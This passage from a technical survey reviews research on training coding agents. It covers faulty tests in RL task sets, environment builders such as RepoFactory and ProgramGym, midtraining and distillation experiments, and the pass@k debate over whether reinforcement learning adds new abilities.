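Two AI models examined each condition that the hidden tests impose on a fix. When either suspected that a condition was unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the bug report but differed from the reference fix on that point, and ran the tests on them. The researchers counted a task as faulty only if its tests rejected a reasonable alternative. They found such faults in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. The AI models still decided what was reasonable. When two of the researchers checked 45 of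 the suspect conditions, they agreed that 33 required something the agent could not have known.

In one task, the bug report asks for a warning when a program uses an outdated feature of pandas, a data analysis library. The report doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the real developers wrote. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO then made the model more likely to write that sentence, even though knowing the wording doesn't make it a better programmer.

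Many of the tasks that a model never solves have faulty tests, though developers often discard them as too hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Discarding the unsolved tasks removes mostly harmless errors, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solves stay in the training set, where they supplied about a fifth of the groups that the model learned from.

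To measure the effect on training, the researchers ran GRPO on Qwen3.5-9B with different sets of 512 tasks. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests to catch wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

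Training on the audited tasks led to higher scores than training on the original ones, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The average gain over the untrained model was 3.9 points with audited tasks and 1.4 with the originals. The differences between the two sets are small, and the individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The sets had the same number of tasks and nearly the same difficulty, and they shared 314 tasks. This is the cleanest evidence in this section that the quality of environments affects what RL achieves, though we don't know whether the same would hold for much larger models or longer training.

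Wrong fixes that pass the tests seemed to matter less. About a quarter of the passing fixes were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong ones made no detectable difference to the final scores. The extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks, so more thorough tests might still help.

Replacing the never-solved tasks led to the highest reward during training but no better results on the held-out benchmarks than the original set. Rising reward during RL is therefore weak evidence that a model is becoming a better programmer.

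### Building whole programs by imitation

Long-horizon agents now do longer jobs than fixing one bug. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, which has an agent write an entire Python project from a specification. The agent never sees the original project, but its code is graded with that project's tests.

RepoFactory doesn't just accept or reject a project. An AI agent can revise the reference code, the specification and the tests over as many as 12 rounds, to raise the score

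$$Q = A \cdot C \cdot S.$$

$A$ is 1 if the reference code passes all the tests and an untouched workspace earns nothing, and 0 otherwise. $C = R/N^2$ measures how closely the parts of the project depend on each other. $N$ is the number of functions, and $R$ counts the pairs in which one function can reach another through a chain of calls, with each function also counted as reaching itself. $S$ measures the amount of work:

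$$S = \log_{10}(\text{lines of code}) + \log_{10}(1 + \text{outside packages}) - 2.$$

For example, a valid project with 4,200 lines and five outside packages has $S \approx 2.4$. If it has 100 functions and 500 reachable pairs, $C = 0.05$, so $Q \approx 0.12$. The calculation takes little compute because no model has to attempt the task. $S$ seems to track difficulty, though a long or tangled program isn't necessarily useful for training. A strong model passed every test in 23.0% of its attempts at the fifth of tasks with the lowest $S$, and in 13.4% of its attempts at the fifth with the highest.

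RepoFactory produced 10,159 environments and had a strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempt each one five times. It kept 10,947 good trajectories from 5,577 of the environments and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate them, using SFT and no RL. The smaller model's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, a gain of 22.6 points. With environments that had not gone through the revision loop, the gain was 17.5 points, about three quarters as large.

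In NL2Repo-Bench, the model also has to build a complete project from a written description, so the test is very close to the training. It also learned from a stronger model that scores 55.9% on the same benchmark. In effect, the experiment transferred much of the stronger model's skill at one kind of task to a weaker one, which is useful but doesn't explain how the stronger model acquired that skill.

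Cui and colleagues used RL to train a model on 3,675 tasks of the same general type. Its NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 25.7% to 28.0% with GRPO and to 33.1% with their step rewards. The comparison is not controlled, because the models, tasks and harnesses differed, but the two models started with similar scores and imitation brought a much larger gain. When a stronger teacher is available, imitation may be the faster way to teach long tasks.

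### Why more trajectories can make a model worse

*From Repositories to Training Environments* also includes a fairer comparison of data sources. The researchers collected 11,000 trajectories from each of six open sets of tasks with the same strong model, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each. Three of the six appear below, with the untrained model and RepoFactory:

| Source of trajectories | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
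|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.8% | 65.8% | 42.4% | 33.7% |
| SWE-smith | 22.6% | 59.4% | 39.0% | 31.5% |
| SWE-rebench | 23.1% | 68.8% | 42.0% | 29.2% |
| OpenSWE | 25.2% | 64.6% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| RepoFactory | 46.4% | 72.2% | 47.6% | 40.5% |

Five of the six open sets lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified, even though that benchmark tests the same kind of bug fixing. The model had already been trained extensively, so copying more solutions to familiar problems could easily do harm. RepoFactory's trajectories improved every score. The same teacher produced all the trajectories, so the teacher's strength alone can't explain the difference.

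Training on SWE-smith's planted bugs gave worse results than training on SWE-rebench's real bugs on SWE-bench Verified and Pro, but better results on Terminal-Bench. With only one training run for each set, this is weak evidence that real bugs are better for training. RepoFactory's large lead on NL2Repo-Bench is unsurprising, because none of the other three sets in the table has tasks that require writing a whole project. Its smaller leads on the other benchmarks are better evidence that its tasks are useful.

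*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) removes the specification as well. The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The researchers built 1,648 of these environments from C, C++, Go and Rust projects, with an average of 404 tests each. They kept a test only if the original program passed it consistently, a dummy program failed it, and it checked the output strictly enough. Construction used about 137 billion tokens, or 83 million per environment.

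They then trained Qwen3.8-27B with SFT on successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On ProgramBench, a benchmark of the same kind of task, the model's average share of tests passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%. But the share of nearly finished programs, those that passed at least 95% of their tests, fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, or from seven programs to three.

A better harness improved results more than training did. Yang and colleagues used separate sessions to analyse the original program, write the new one and review it. With this harness, the untrained model passed 55.71% of the tests and the trained model 56.25%, so the advantage from training shrank from 8.0 points to 0.5. Much of what the model learned from the trajectories may have been how to organise the work, which the harness provides without training.

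### Transfer to other kinds of work

The table below compares gains over the starting model on tests that closely resemble the training tasks with gains on less similar tests.

| Environments | Starting model | Number used | Method | Similar test | Less similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Universe | Qwen3-30B-A3B | not stated | RL | about +10 points | none |
| SWE-Gym, audited | Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | RL | +5.4 and +2.4 | none |
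| SWE-rebench's successor | Qwen3.8-27B | 2,115 | GRPO | +11.8 | −3.6 and −10.1 |
| SWE-rebench's successor | Qwen3.8-27B | 2,115 | SPROUT | +21.6 | +3.5 and +14.6 |
| RepoFactory | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5,577 | imitation | +22.6 | +1.3 to +6.8 |
| ProgramGym | Qwen3.8-27B | up to 1,648 | imitation | +8.0 | none |

In every experiment that tested agents on tasks both similar to and different from the training tasks, the gain was larger on the similar ones. Training on one kind of task can also worsen performance on another, as it did with GRPO. A laboratory that wants a generally capable coding agent therefore has a reason to buy or build many kinds of environments.

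RepoFactory is the best evidence here for transfer between different coding tasks. After learning to write whole projects, its model scored 6.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, 5.2 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 6.8 points higher on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. All of its training projects were in Python, and it gained only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses other programming languages.

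Surge AI reports that SFT and RL on office work improved a model's coding scores. The skills could plausibly carry over, because both kinds of work require an agent to follow instructions, use tools and keep track of a long task. If so, some of the progress in coding may have come from environments that contain no code. But Surge used both SFT and RL, so the result doesn't show that RL caused the improvement. Surge also sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful beyond the work they simulate.

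## Experiments that change midtraining data and imitation data

The student model in the RepoFactory experiment gained 22.6 points by imitating a stronger model, without RL. To see how far coding agents can get this way, several groups have trained copies of one base model with different midtraining data, different trajectories to imitate, or both. Midtraining usually added a few points. Better trajectories helped much more, but they came from models that others had already trained to be good agents.

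### Turning pull requests into practice for agents

A pull request records what a developer changed, but not how the developer found the right files or what happened when a test failed. *daVinci-Dev* (January 2026) describes two kinds of midtraining data that supply some of the missing steps.

One kind reconstructs the work from the finished pull request. Each example contains, in this order:

1. the name of the repository and the bug report, if there is one
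2. the full text of the relevant files as they were before the change
3. a summary of the change, written by a language model
4. the edits in the order the developer made them, each with a clearer version of the original commit message

The model therefore reads the code before it predicts the edits, roughly as an agent would. The researchers made 68.6 billion tokens of this data, which contains no command output because nobody ran the software.

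The other kind consists of recorded trajectories of GLM-4.6, a model from Z.ai, attempting tasks in working containers. The recordings include its commands, the error messages and the test results. About 18,500 attempts passed the tests and 55,500 failed. The researchers used both groups for midtraining, because a failed attempt still shows how real software responds to an edit.

NVIDIA's midtraining data also includes histories of single files. The model reads the original file and every later commit, then writes out the final version. In a short test, Singhal and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture that included this edit data reproduced 29.8% of files exactly, compared with 1.3% for a model trained without it. But neither this measure nor the model's loss on held-out code reliably predicted how good an agent it would be after SFT. This is a reason to be cautious about Cursor's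 finding that lower loss predicts higher RL reward.

### The Nemotron recipe

In October 2026, Singhal and colleagues reported tests of their midtraining recipe on two NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Super (120 billion). They gave each model identical SFT with and without midtraining. After 500 billion tokens of midtraining, Lightning's score rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 32.0% to 35.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The results for Super were more mixed:

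| Midtraining tokens | SFT tokens | DeepSWE | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 billion | 6.4% | 71.3% | 65.9% | 52.1% |
| 65 billion | 33 billion | 10.4% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 51.7% |
| 280 billion | 33 billion | 12.4% | 72.1% | 67.4% | 52.2% |
| none | 100 billion | 11.7% | 72.9% | 69.0% | 53.9% |
| 65 billion | 100 billion | 13.5% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
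| 280 billion | 100 billion | 15.7% | 74.3% | 67.9% | 51.8% |

DeepSWE is the closest of these benchmarks to long-horizon work. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, which limits the risk of leaked answers. After the longer SFT, midtraining raised Super's score from 11.7% to 15.7%, a gain of four or five tasks. The researchers acknowledge that each comparison is a single run, and they estimate that DeepSWE scores vary by about 2 points between runs. The improvement is probably real, because the score rose with each increase in midtraining at both lengths of SFT, but its size is uncertain.

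The researchers didn't test whether the same tokens would have helped more as extra SFT, but their results allow a rough comparison. Super with 65 billion tokens of midtraining and 33 billion of SFT was trained on about as many tokens as Super with 100 billion tokens of SFT alone. The SFT-only version scored higher on all four benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. At this scale, the case for midtraining therefore depends on what it adds to an already long SFT stage, or on avoiding the damage that too much SFT can do to later RL. NVIDIA ran RL after midtraining for only 20 steps on Lightning. The midtrained model kept its lead of about 2 points, but neither version clearly improved.

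An earlier experiment on Lightning shows which part of the data mattered. The researchers ran 100 billion tokens of midtraining with and without agentic traces, their term for recorded trajectories, and then applied the same SFT:

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified in Codex | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.7% | 42.1% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
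| without traces | 60.5% | 45.9% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| with traces | 63.5% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

In the OpenHands harness, ordinary software data added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified. The traces added another 3.0 points, although they made up only 10 to 15% of the mixture. Much of this midtraining therefore worked by imitation, as SFT does. The model scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified when it was trained to predict tool output as well as the agent's own actions.

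The largest gains came in harnesses where the model had been weak. Lightning's score rose by 19 points in the Codex harness. Midtraining Super on 65 billion tokens barely changed its score in OpenHands but raised it by an average of 8.6 points in five other harnesses. As with GLM-5, part of the improvement was in adapting to different harnesses.

### What daVinci-Dev gained from better trajectories

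The *daVinci-Dev* researchers trained two base models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, without any RL of their own. They varied both the midtraining and the trajectories for SFT. One set came from SWE-smith's planted bugs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced most of it. The other consisted of GLM-4.6's successful attempts at tasks from real pull requests. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Trajectories for SFT | Midtraining | 32B model | 72B model |
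|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | none | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| SWE-smith | pull requests | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | none | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | pull requests | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | pull requests and recorded trajectories | 56.1% | 58.5% |

The best models reached 56.1% and 58.5%, but most of that came from SFT. Without midtraining, switching to GLM-4.6's trajectories raised the scores by more than 18 points. Adding the full midtraining then raised them by only 3.1 points at 32B and 1.9 at 72B. We can't tell what made these trajectories better, because they came from a different teacher, covered different tasks, and contained about six times as many tokens.

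For the 72B model, the first four rows cover every combination of midtraining and trajectory source, so they show how the two interact. Pull-request midtraining added 8.4 points with the SWE-smith trajectories but only 1.6 with GLM-4.6's. If the gains from midtraining and better trajectories had added up, the model with both would have scored 65.0%, but it scored 58.2%, so the gains partly overlapped. Midtraining contributed between 1.6 and 8.4 of the 20.2 points gained, depending on which change is counted first, and better trajectories contributed the rest.

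### How much of Kimi-Dev's score came from imitation

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, also started from Qwen2.5-72B. Their model scored 48.6% on SWE-bench Verified after SFT on 5,016 public trajectories from SWE-smith. This was not a result of imitation alone, because the model had already gone through three other stages:

1. midtraining on about 150 billion tokens, of which about 80 billion were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent work (20 billion tokens repeated four times)
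2. SFT on written-out reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1
3. RL on writing fixes and tests, with the results of running them as the reward

These stages prepared the model for Agentless, a workflow with fixed steps in which the model first names the faulty files and then edits them. Training on agent trajectories came afterwards. To find out which stage had helped, the researchers trained the original base model and the model from the end of each stage on the same trajectories.

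With only 100 trajectories, the version with RL did as well as the base model did with all 5,016. But the version with midtraining alone had roughly caught up with the RL version by 200 trajectories. With all 5,016, the midtrained version scored about 46.0%, a figure *daVinci-Dev* reads from Yang and colleagues' chart. The untrained base reached 38.0% in *daVinci-Dev*'s own test. On these figures, midtraining supplied about 8 of the 10.6 points between the base model and the finished one, and the reasoning SFT and RL the other 2.6. The split is approximate because it combines measurements from two teams. RL in a fixed workflow can improve an agent, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also reports, but here it probably contributed less than midtraining.

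Kimi-Dev's earlier training no longer gave an advantage when the SFT used better trajectories. *daVinci-Dev* reports that the finished Kimi-Dev model scored 56.2% after SFT on GLM-4.6's successful attempts. The original Qwen model, which had none of Kimi-Dev's earlier training, scored 56.6% after the same SFT.

### Filling in missing functions

In July 2026, Wang, Liang and colleagues tried midtraining that requires neither pull requests nor recorded attempts (*Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*). They hid a function in a Python file, and the model had to rebuild it from the code above and below. They reasoned that a function call resembles a tool call, because in both cases a program sends a request, receives a result computed elsewhere and continues from there.

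Some functions are too simple to teach anything, and others are impossible to guess. The researchers chose functions by a score of roughly this form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H \cdot I}{H + I}\,\rho.$$

$H$ measures how complex the function is, $I$ measures how much the surrounding code reveals about it, and $\rho$ lowers the score of functions that remain too hard to infer. In the researchers' example, $H = 0.40$ and $I = 0.48$ give a score of about 0.22 without a penalty, well above their threshold of 0.08. They would leave out a very simple function with $H = 0.05$ and the same $I$, because it would score about 0.05.

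Gemini-3-Flash wrote an explanation and a replacement for each hidden function, and a second check kept the best 400,000 examples. The models then went through existing SFT pipelines. The last column gives the score each pipeline's developers reported without this midtraining; the Qwen3-8B score comes from *SWE-Lego* (2026).

| Model | SFT pipeline | SWE-bench Verified without midtraining | With midtraining | Pipeline developers' score |
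|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | R2E-Gym | 15.0% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SWE-smith | 12.3% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | R2E-Gym | 26.2% | 29.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | SWE-Lego | 31.8% | 35.0% | 42.2% |

The gains of 2.8 to 5.3 points across three pipelines are good evidence that the method works with more than one set of trajectories. But in two of the four cases, the midtrained model scored below the developers' version without midtraining. To avoid overfitting on SWE-Lego, Wang and colleagues trained for half as many passes over the data as its developers did. Some of the benefit might disappear with a stronger SFT stage, as it did in *daVinci-Dev*.

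A smaller experiment separated the effect of filling in functions from the effect of Gemini's explanations. Averaged over SWE-bench Verified and another set of bug reports, midtraining without explanations added 1.2 points. Explanations that the 7B model wrote for itself raised the gain to 1.7, and Gemini's raised it to 2.4. So about half of the gain came from filling in functions, and less than a third depended on having a stronger teacher. The midtrained 14B model also took 23.6 steps per solved task instead of 15.1, so some of its improvement may have come from working longer.

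### Where the trajectories came from

Nearly all these experiments used material from a stronger model:

| Experiment | Borrowed material | Model that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi-Dev* | written-out reasoning | DeepSeek R1 |
| *Kimi-Dev* | agent trajectories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| *daVinci-Dev* | summaries of pull requests | Qwen3-235B |
| *daVinci-Dev* | agent trajectories | GLM-4.6 |
| Nemotron recipe | most of the SFT trajectories | GLM-5.2 |
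| Fill-in-the-middle | explanations and replacement functions | Gemini-3-Flash |

The same is true of *SWE-Next* (2026), whose trajectories came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, and of ProgramGym's fine-tuning, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The students' gains therefore came partly from the training of their teachers. NVIDIA's comparisons of SFT with and without midtraining involved no RL. But Z.ai had trained GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, with RL on more than 10,000 software tasks. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 in a similar way, Super's SFT passed on some skill that came from RL.

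Environments also contributed to the result. For SFT, *daVinci-Dev* used only the recorded GLM-4.6 attempts that passed the tests, about a quarter of the total. Identifying them required working containers and graders.

The way trajectories are built matters too, even with a strong teacher. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares several ways of building them while keeping the teacher, harness and student training the same. Its best method improved the student's score by up to 10.8 points over simpler ones and reduced the cost per task by about 15%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the choice of teacher affected how long training remained useful. An earlier model gained little after one pass through reasoning examples from DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Super kept improving over several passes through examples from Kimi K3.

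### Why distillation can't explain the leader's first gain

Distillation is a good explanation of how followers catch up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness, according to figures that Yang and colleagues collected. Anyone with recordings of its attempts could train another model to pick up some of the same habits without running RL. That model doesn't have to try thousands of approaches to find ones that work, because the recordings already include them.

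But the first model to reach a given level has no better model to copy. A company can distil a larger unreleased model into the one it sells, or combine specialist models as DeepSeek does, but it must first improve the larger model or the specialists by some other means. It can also train a model on the model's own successful attempts. The new information then comes from the grader that identified the successes, so this is closer to RL than to copying a stronger model.

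Ordinary code and pull requests don't have this limitation, because human developers wrote them without a stronger model's help, so they could have improved the leading models of 2024. But after good SFT, such data added only about one point in NVIDIA's tests and between one and two in *daVinci-Dev*. The gain was larger, 4.7 to 8.4 points, when *daVinci-Dev* used the SWE-smith trajectories. A company at the frontier may be closer to the SWE-smith case, because it has no better agent to imitate. Even this comparison involves some distillation, because a language model wrote the summaries and improved the commit messages.

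The leading companies may also get more from midtraining if they do far more of it than NVIDIA did, as Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to. Smaller experiments suggest that the gains continue for some time. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that agent performance improved by more than 6% over 340 billion tokens of agentic midtraining and kept rising throughout. The *daVinci-Dev* models were also still improving when midtraining ended.

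### The distance to the frontier

*daVinci-Dev* reported 58.5% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 76.4% that Vals AI measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. Allowing for the different harnesses, midtraining closed only about a tenth of the gap with Opus 4.5 that remained after SFT. Later frontier models scored close to 100% on the same test.

The gap is wider on DeepSWE. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Midtraining raised the score of NVIDIA's Super from 11.7% to 15.7%, which closed about 7% of its gap to GPT-5.5.

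NVIDIA's released version of Super scored 24.6%, compared with 13.5% for the experimental version with the same amount of midtraining and the longer SFT. The released model had also gone through RL and distillation from specialists. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes one specialist that NVIDIA trained with RL on complete terminal, coding and search tasks, with up to two hours per attempt. The 11-point difference is larger than any gain from midtraining on this benchmark, but NVIDIA also changed the SFT data, so we can't attribute all of it to RL. The released model scored 45 points below GPT-5.5, and differences in size, pretraining and harness could account for some of that gap.

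## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

A model that imitates a stronger teacher can learn behaviour it would never have produced alone. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, so training can only reinforce successes it has already produced at least once. Some researchers conclude that RL adds no abilities and only makes a model more likely to use the ones it has. If they are right, the model's earlier training limits what RL can achieve, and pretraining and midtraining deserve much of the credit for better coding agents.

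### Pass@k

Researchers test this claim with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model fixes a certain bug in 2% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. If RL then raises the single-attempt rate to 50%, the model may still have learned nothing new, since it could already fix the bug occasionally.

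In practice, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 64 attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@8 is 12.5%.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its tasks, and RL can raise it at small $k$ while lowering it at large $k$. For example, before RL a model might solve each of 80 tasks out of 100 in 10% of attempts and never solve the other 20. After RL, it might solve each of 70 tasks in 60% of attempts and never solve the other 30. Its single-attempt score would rise from 8% to 42%, but its score with 128 attempts per task would fall from 80% to 70%. The two versions would score the same at about 20 attempts.

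### The 2025 paper

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing pattern in real models. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the current dispute and was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference.

For mathematics, the study compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that others had trained by RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the original 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. The researchers also trained a model with RL themselves. During training, its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

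A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, which would inflate pass@k at large $k$. To check for this, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On one benchmark, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL version for 23 of 25.

Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. One of the coding models had 832 steps of RL on about 12,000 competition-style problems, and its curve crossed its starting model's in the same way. The curve of DeepCoder-14B, a stronger model, did too. But DeepCoder's starting model had learned from DeepSeek R1, which was itself trained with RL, so some of the "existing" abilities in that comparison came from earlier RL.

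Yue and colleagues also argue that the original models could already produce the RL models' reasoning. Each original could solve almost every problem that its RL version could. The original also gave the RL model's answers high probability, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 beat its original at every $k$, which suggests it had learned something new from its teacher.

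These results are good evidence that the RL runs of the time mostly made existing solutions more likely. They are weaker evidence about coding agents, because each model wrote a single answer without running anything. The researchers suggest that RL may have added so little because the models didn't interact with an environment over several turns.

### Replies on longer training and harder problems

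*ProRL* (2025) reported that longer RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile that result with the crossing curves. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. RL on the common digits narrowed the range of images the network could classify within $k$ attempts. RL on the rare digits widened it at first, but with longer training the network forgot the common ones and its pass@k fell.

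They found a similar trade-off in language models. When the training problems were a mixture of easy and hard, RL mostly improved performance on the easy ones, although the hard ones did more to extend what the model could solve. This may explain why Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics and code, where the original models were already strong, while other researchers saw expansion on less familiar tasks. The experiment with digits differs greatly from software engineering, but it shows that an average score can hide gains on hard problems if the model also forgets how to solve easy ones.

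### Agents that search

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that searches for information over several turns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either with RL or by having it imitate worked solutions to them. The hardest test questions required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality.

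With one attempt per question, the RL model scored 33.5% on these questions and the original model scored 36.3%. With 64 attempts, the RL model solved 81 of the 100 questions and the original solved 77. The researchers conclude from this that RL had expanded the agent's abilities. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

The evidence that RL adds abilities is thin. The RL model solved five questions that the original didn't and failed one that the original solved. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems not used in training, each model solved three that the other didn't. The original model may also have been able to solve some of the five questions already, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than half the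 time.

Their explanation of the result also sounds closer to selection, because they found that RL shifted probability towards search strategies the original model already used and added few new ones.

The imitating model solved only 73 of the questions, and its searches became much less varied. In 64 attempts at each question, it used an average of 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model. Imitation can therefore narrow what an agent does, even though it widened the range of the model distilled from R1.

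### Agents that revise code

The most relevant reply comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They used RL to train Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on multi-turn tasks, including coding, database queries and tool use. In the main coding task, the model submits a program, sees the unit test results and revises the program, with up to ten turns. The RL models stayed ahead of their starting models even with 128 attempts per task. The same happened on Terminal-Bench, which is closer to real agent work.

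This is good evidence that the crossing curves don't carry over to every kind of RL, but it doesn't prove that the RL models could do things that were impossible for the starting model. In these studies, "cannot do" means "did not do in $k$ attempts." A starting model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts will fail all 128 attempts about 88% of the time. No finite number of attempts can fully settle the question, because even a model that writes random text would eventually write a correct program.

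The advantage of RL depended on how many turns the agent had. The table shows the percentage of coding problems the agent solved at least once in eight attempts. "Mixed limits" is a variant of GRPO that varied the turn limit during training.

| Model | Training | Quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
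| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, mixed limits | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, mixed limits | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

Ordinary GRPO raised each model's score by about 10 points with all ten turns, but lowered both models' scores with a quarter of the turns. The short limit didn't make the problems impossible, because the model could have submitted a correct program on its first turn.

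To find out why, the researchers gave the 4B model the same half-finished attempts before and after RL and compared the next steps. The RL model's next program was better in only 46.8% of cases. They then had a small language model damage the code at random points so that it passed fewer tests. From the damaged code, the RL model took the better next step in 67.3% of cases and went on to solve the problem 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. RL had mainly made the model better at recovering from mistakes, though the introduced errors may differ from those that agents make themselves.

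Zhu and colleagues also found that the starting model gave fairly normal probabilities to the RL model's individual actions, but gave its complete successful trajectories far lower probability than the RL model did. They suggest that RL teaches a model to combine plausible steps into long sequences that it would otherwise rarely complete. That fits their other results, but these probabilities are a poor test of ability because the starting model might solve the same task in different words, and small differences in wording add up over a long trajectory.

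### Composer's best-of-K result

The main evidence from a large commercial coding agent is in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report*. It shows that average performance and best-of-K performance, the best result among K attempts, both rose during RL on CursorBench and on another set of held-out tasks. Cursor's researchers conclude that RL was expanding the range of correct solutions the model could find as well as making known ones more likely.

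The rise in the best-of-K score shows that RL did not improve the average at the expense of variety, at least at the K that Cursor used. But the score can also rise when RL only makes existing abilities more reliable. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a task from 2% to 10%. Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts then rises from 15% to 57%, even though it could already solve the task before RL. To support the claim that RL added abilities, Cursor would have to show that the starting model's score levels off after many attempts and that the trained model solves tasks beyond that level.

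NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that after RL on repairing code in a fixed workflow, the model's average score as an agent on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, and its pass@4 rose from 64.2% to 65.0%. The gains are small and pass@4 covers only four attempts, so the result is compatible with either view.

### Near-misses in a trillion-parameter model

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) looked at what a strong model gets wrong before RL. They used RL, without SFT, to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, its score rose from one task in 20 to five in 20.

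Most of the starting model's failed attempts on DeepSWE came close to succeeding. In the median failed attempt, the program passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. After RL, it placed them as instructed. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to finish the work, for example by checking every requirement and writing its own tests.

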